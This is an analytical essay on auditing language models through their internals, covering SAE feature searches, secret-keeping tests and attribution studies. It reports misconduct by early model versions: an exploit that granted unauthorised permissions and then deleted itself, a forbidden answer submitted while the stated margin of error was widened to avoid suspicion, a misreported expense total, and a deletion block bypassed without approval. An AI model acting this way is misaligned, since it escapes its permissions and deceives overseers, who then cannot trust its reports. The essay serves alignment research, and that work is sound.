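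Anthropic also used features to help explain misconduct. In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview found an exploit that gave it permissions it was not supposed to have, and designed the exploit to delete itself afterwards. In another, the model accidentally saw a forbidden answer, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious. Features for concealment or avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes. In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic took this activity as a sign that these early versions knew their actions were deceptive, even where their written reasoning was unclear about this. Anthropic later drew a similar conclusion about reckless actions by a successor, Mythos 5.

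A concealment latent is weaker evidence of a model's knowledge than this suggests, because it might also fire when the model processes text about concealment. A stronger activation does not always mean more danger, either. According to *Section 4b*, when the researchers increased the activation of a latent for unsafe or risky code, the model's persistence in searching for login credentials fell from about 0.9 to almost 0, and refusals rose to 100 per cent. The latent seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong, so an auditor who sees it fire has to read on to find out whether the model took the action.

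### Showing that a model cannot hide a problem

*Section 4a*, a companion summary, reports that Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview but considered the remaining risks non-negligible. Some of the evidence for this finding came from tests that do not depend on a feature dictionary and instead measure whether the model could hide such a goal.

In one test, Anthropic gave a model a password and told it never to reveal the password, even in its reasoning. Another model then tried to extract it. No Claude model tested kept the secret reliably over long conversations, and Mythos Preview had still not revealed it after 100 turns in only about 15 per cent of investigations.

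Another test asked the model to take a particular action 1 per cent of the time. A model that can act at such a low rate could misbehave too rarely for an audit to detect, yet still cause harm across millions of conversations. Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 trials when it had no source of randomness or suggested method. A model that followed the instruction would have taken it about 40 times.

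Anthropic was "moderately confident" that if Mythos Preview had a coherent misaligned goal, it could not keep that goal secret well enough to pass the alignment assessment. The company listed three limits: its secret-keeping tests differed from the situations of interest, the secret was in the prompt, which may make it unrealistically hard to keep, and the model might have underperformed deliberately. An auditor whose feature search found nothing concerning would still benefit from secret-keeping tests, because the two methods can fail for different reasons.

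### From features to descriptions in Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes an analysis of the model's internals that used a natural language autoencoder instead of SAE latents. An investigating agent read descriptions of activations in transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and looked for differences between those descriptions and the model's visible reasoning. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model.

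In one transcript, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two charges covered the same receipt. It wrote that it would include both and note the overlap. The descriptions at those tokens included "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt mentioned no grader. The final report counted the receipt twice and omitted the note. In another transcript, the model worked around a block on deleting data. The user had not approved this, but the descriptions suggested that the model believed they had.

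These readings suggest motives for behaviour that monitoring had already caught. They are only leads, because such descriptions often contain invented details. The analysis also covered only transcripts in which monitoring had caught something, so it could not find a problem in a transcript that looked innocent.

The executive summary of the Opus 5 card reports that Anthropic found no sandbagging, malicious actions or evasion of oversight when it monitored the model's use inside the company. This finding comes from observed behaviour, and the analysis of the model's internals adds little to it. Anthropic also warned that a sufficiently clever model trying to hide its intentions could fool the company's assessments.

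### Tracing known problems to latents at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers have used SAEs to explain problems they already knew about. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. The model had also become misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable for the same prompt, and looked for latents that made the misaligned answers more likely.

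Their SAEs typically have about 2 million latents, so removing each one and rerunning the model would take too much compute. They estimated the effects with attribution instead. For latent $i$ at one token of the prompt, the estimate is

$$\delta_i = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ its average over many prompts and $\mathbf{d}_i$ the latent's direction. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ gives the rate at which small changes to $\mathbf{x}$ raise the loss, which is minus the log probability of the answer. Suppose the activation is 3 above average along $\mathbf{d}_i$, and each unit in that direction raises the answer's log probability by 0.2. Then $\delta_i = 0.6$, and moving the activation back to its average would reduce the answer's probability to about 55 per cent of its former value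 ($e^{-0.6}$).

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these estimates over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the result for the acceptable answer from the result for the misaligned one. They then steered models with the 100 highest-ranking latents and found that many changed the rate of misaligned answers. The formula uses the activation's position along $\mathbf{d}_i$ rather than the latent's strength, so it can identify a relevant direction even when the encoder leaves the latent inactive.

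The researchers repeated the analysis on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs of answers. The same latent ranked first in both analyses. Turning it up in models without these problems increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and inappropriate endorsement by 40 per cent. It fired most strongly on long political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers, so they named it "provocative". An auditor relying on a label based only on the political arguments would have had little reason to connect the latent with either problem.

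The study also compared attribution with ranking latents by how much their activations differ between two models, and found more latents that could steer the behaviour in the top 100 by attribution. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by activation differences to work even less well after training that teaches many behaviours at once. Anthropic's comparisons for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ranked latents this way over post-training, which covers many behaviours. This is another reason to give little weight to the absence of worrying latents from Anthropic's lists.

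Attribution cannot replace those lists in a search for unknown problems, because an auditor with a clean report has no bad answer to trace.

### How optimists, sceptics and critics disagree

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He imagines something like a brain scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing tendencies such as lying or seeking power. This goal is less demanding than enumerative safety, since a tool could detect most problems without a complete list of features. A feature search alone still seems well short of it, given that SAEs provided little benefit to the agents in *AuditBench*.

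Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards, but values it as one of several imperfect defences because it may sometimes catch what the others miss. His team gave SAE research a lower priority after Smith and colleagues' study of probes for harmful intent. Google DeepMind based its argument about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's lack of ability, so it did not need to claim which features the model contains.

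Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A tool that detected 70 per cent of problems would meet Amodei's hope of catching most of them, but would fall far short of the reliability that Nanda doubts interpretability can reach. If the prior chance of a problem were 5 per cent and the tool raised no false alarms, a clean report would lower that chance to about 1.6 per cent. This reduction is useful, but not enough to rely on if the problem could be catastrophic.

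Outside critics focus on what developers infer from their evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but argues that some verdicts are stronger than the methods justify. According to the post, monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it does not write down, and the card underestimates the model's awareness of tests. The post adds that most of the evaluators belong to the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

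The concern about unwritten reasoning supports examining a model's internals, but the concern about shared assumptions also applies to feature searches, because language models write most of the labels and often judge the results. Zvi Mowshowitz's criticism in *Claude Opus 4.6* is broader. He agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 but wrote that Anthropic's assessment process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged some of this, saying that it was becoming harder to rule out dangerous capabilities with confidence and that its decision about automated AI research relied partly on a survey of 16 employees.

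### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The disagreement depends largely on how complete a dictionary has to be. Enumerative safety needs all the features that matter, while Amodei's goal needs only enough to reveal most problems. Developers could help show how complete their dictionaries are by publishing lists of safety-relevant concepts with the feature recall for each. Improving recall would support the optimists, at least for concepts that people can name, but the sceptics could still point to concepts that nobody put on the list.

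People also disagree about whether examining internals finds problems that behavioural tests miss, though there is some evidence that it does. Anthropic compared what Mythos Preview wrote about being tested with descriptions of its activations. According to *Section 4b*, only the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in 6.5 per cent of turns, only the text did in 0.8 per cent, and both did in 0.3 per cent. A monitor that read only the text would have missed about 86 per cent of the turns in which either method found awareness.

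The same figures show that the internal method missed most of the turns in which the model wrote about being tested. The model did so in 1.1 per cent of all turns, and the descriptions showed awareness in only about 27 per cent of those (0.3 per cent of all turns). Some of the 6.5 per cent may also be false alarms, and a model may represent a test differently from a deception. The equivalent figure for feature searches would be the number of confirmed problems that latents revealed in transcripts that behavioural monitors had passed.

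The optimistic view also depends on detection rates from models with planted problems carrying over to problems that nobody planted. A developer could test this by collecting episodes of unplanted misconduct, such as those Anthropic discovered in early versions of Mythos Preview, running its feature search without telling the auditor where they are, and counting how many it finds. These episodes would still be biased towards misconduct that someone could notice. The OpenAI study falls between the two kinds of evidence, because the fine-tuning planted bad health advice and the broader misalignment followed from it.

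### Wording a clean result

Suppose a developer searches a model's features for signs of deception and finds none. It might announce:

> We examined 3 million features inside the model and found no deception. The model does not deceive its users.

This is an overclaim, because it treats "not found" as "not present", and the number of latents gives no information about which concepts they cover. After the same audit, with invented figures, the developer could instead write:

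> We searched the released version of the model for signs of deceiving users. We read layers 20, 40 and 60 of 80 on 3,000 transcripts of coding and customer service. Each layer had its own sparse autoencoder with 1 million latents, trained on web text, chat and reinforcement-learning transcripts. On the audit transcripts, the autoencoders left 22 to 31 per cent of the variance unexplained, measured after removing the dominant direction. We listed 40 concepts before the search. Twelve had no matching latent, so we have no feature evidence about them. For the other 28, the matching latents fired in 35 to 90 per cent of transcripts known to contain the concept. None of their activations in the audit led us to a case of deception. The same procedure found the problem in 18 of 40 models with planted problems and flagged 2 of 20 harmless controls. We did not test languages other than English, tasks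 longer than 50,000 tokens, or triggers absent from our prompts. We did not search for concepts stored in nonlinear form.

The detection rate is 45 per cent and 90 per cent of harmless models get a clean report, so a clean report lowers the chance that a model is harmful from a prior of 5 per cent to about 3.1 per cent.

Anthropic's warning about the Sonnet 4.5 experiments is much more careful than the overclaim, but it does not give enough information for this calculation. In it, Anthropic acknowledges that the search could have missed deception but does not state how often the search misses deception that is known to be present.

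The statement should also name the model version. Anthropic analysed the internals of several early versions of Mythos Preview and cautioned that their behaviour might not fully represent the final version's. The Opus 5 analysis likewise used activations from an earlier version. If a developer continues training after a feature search, it should repeat the search on the version it releases and check that the SAE reconstructs that version's activations as well as it did the earlier version's.
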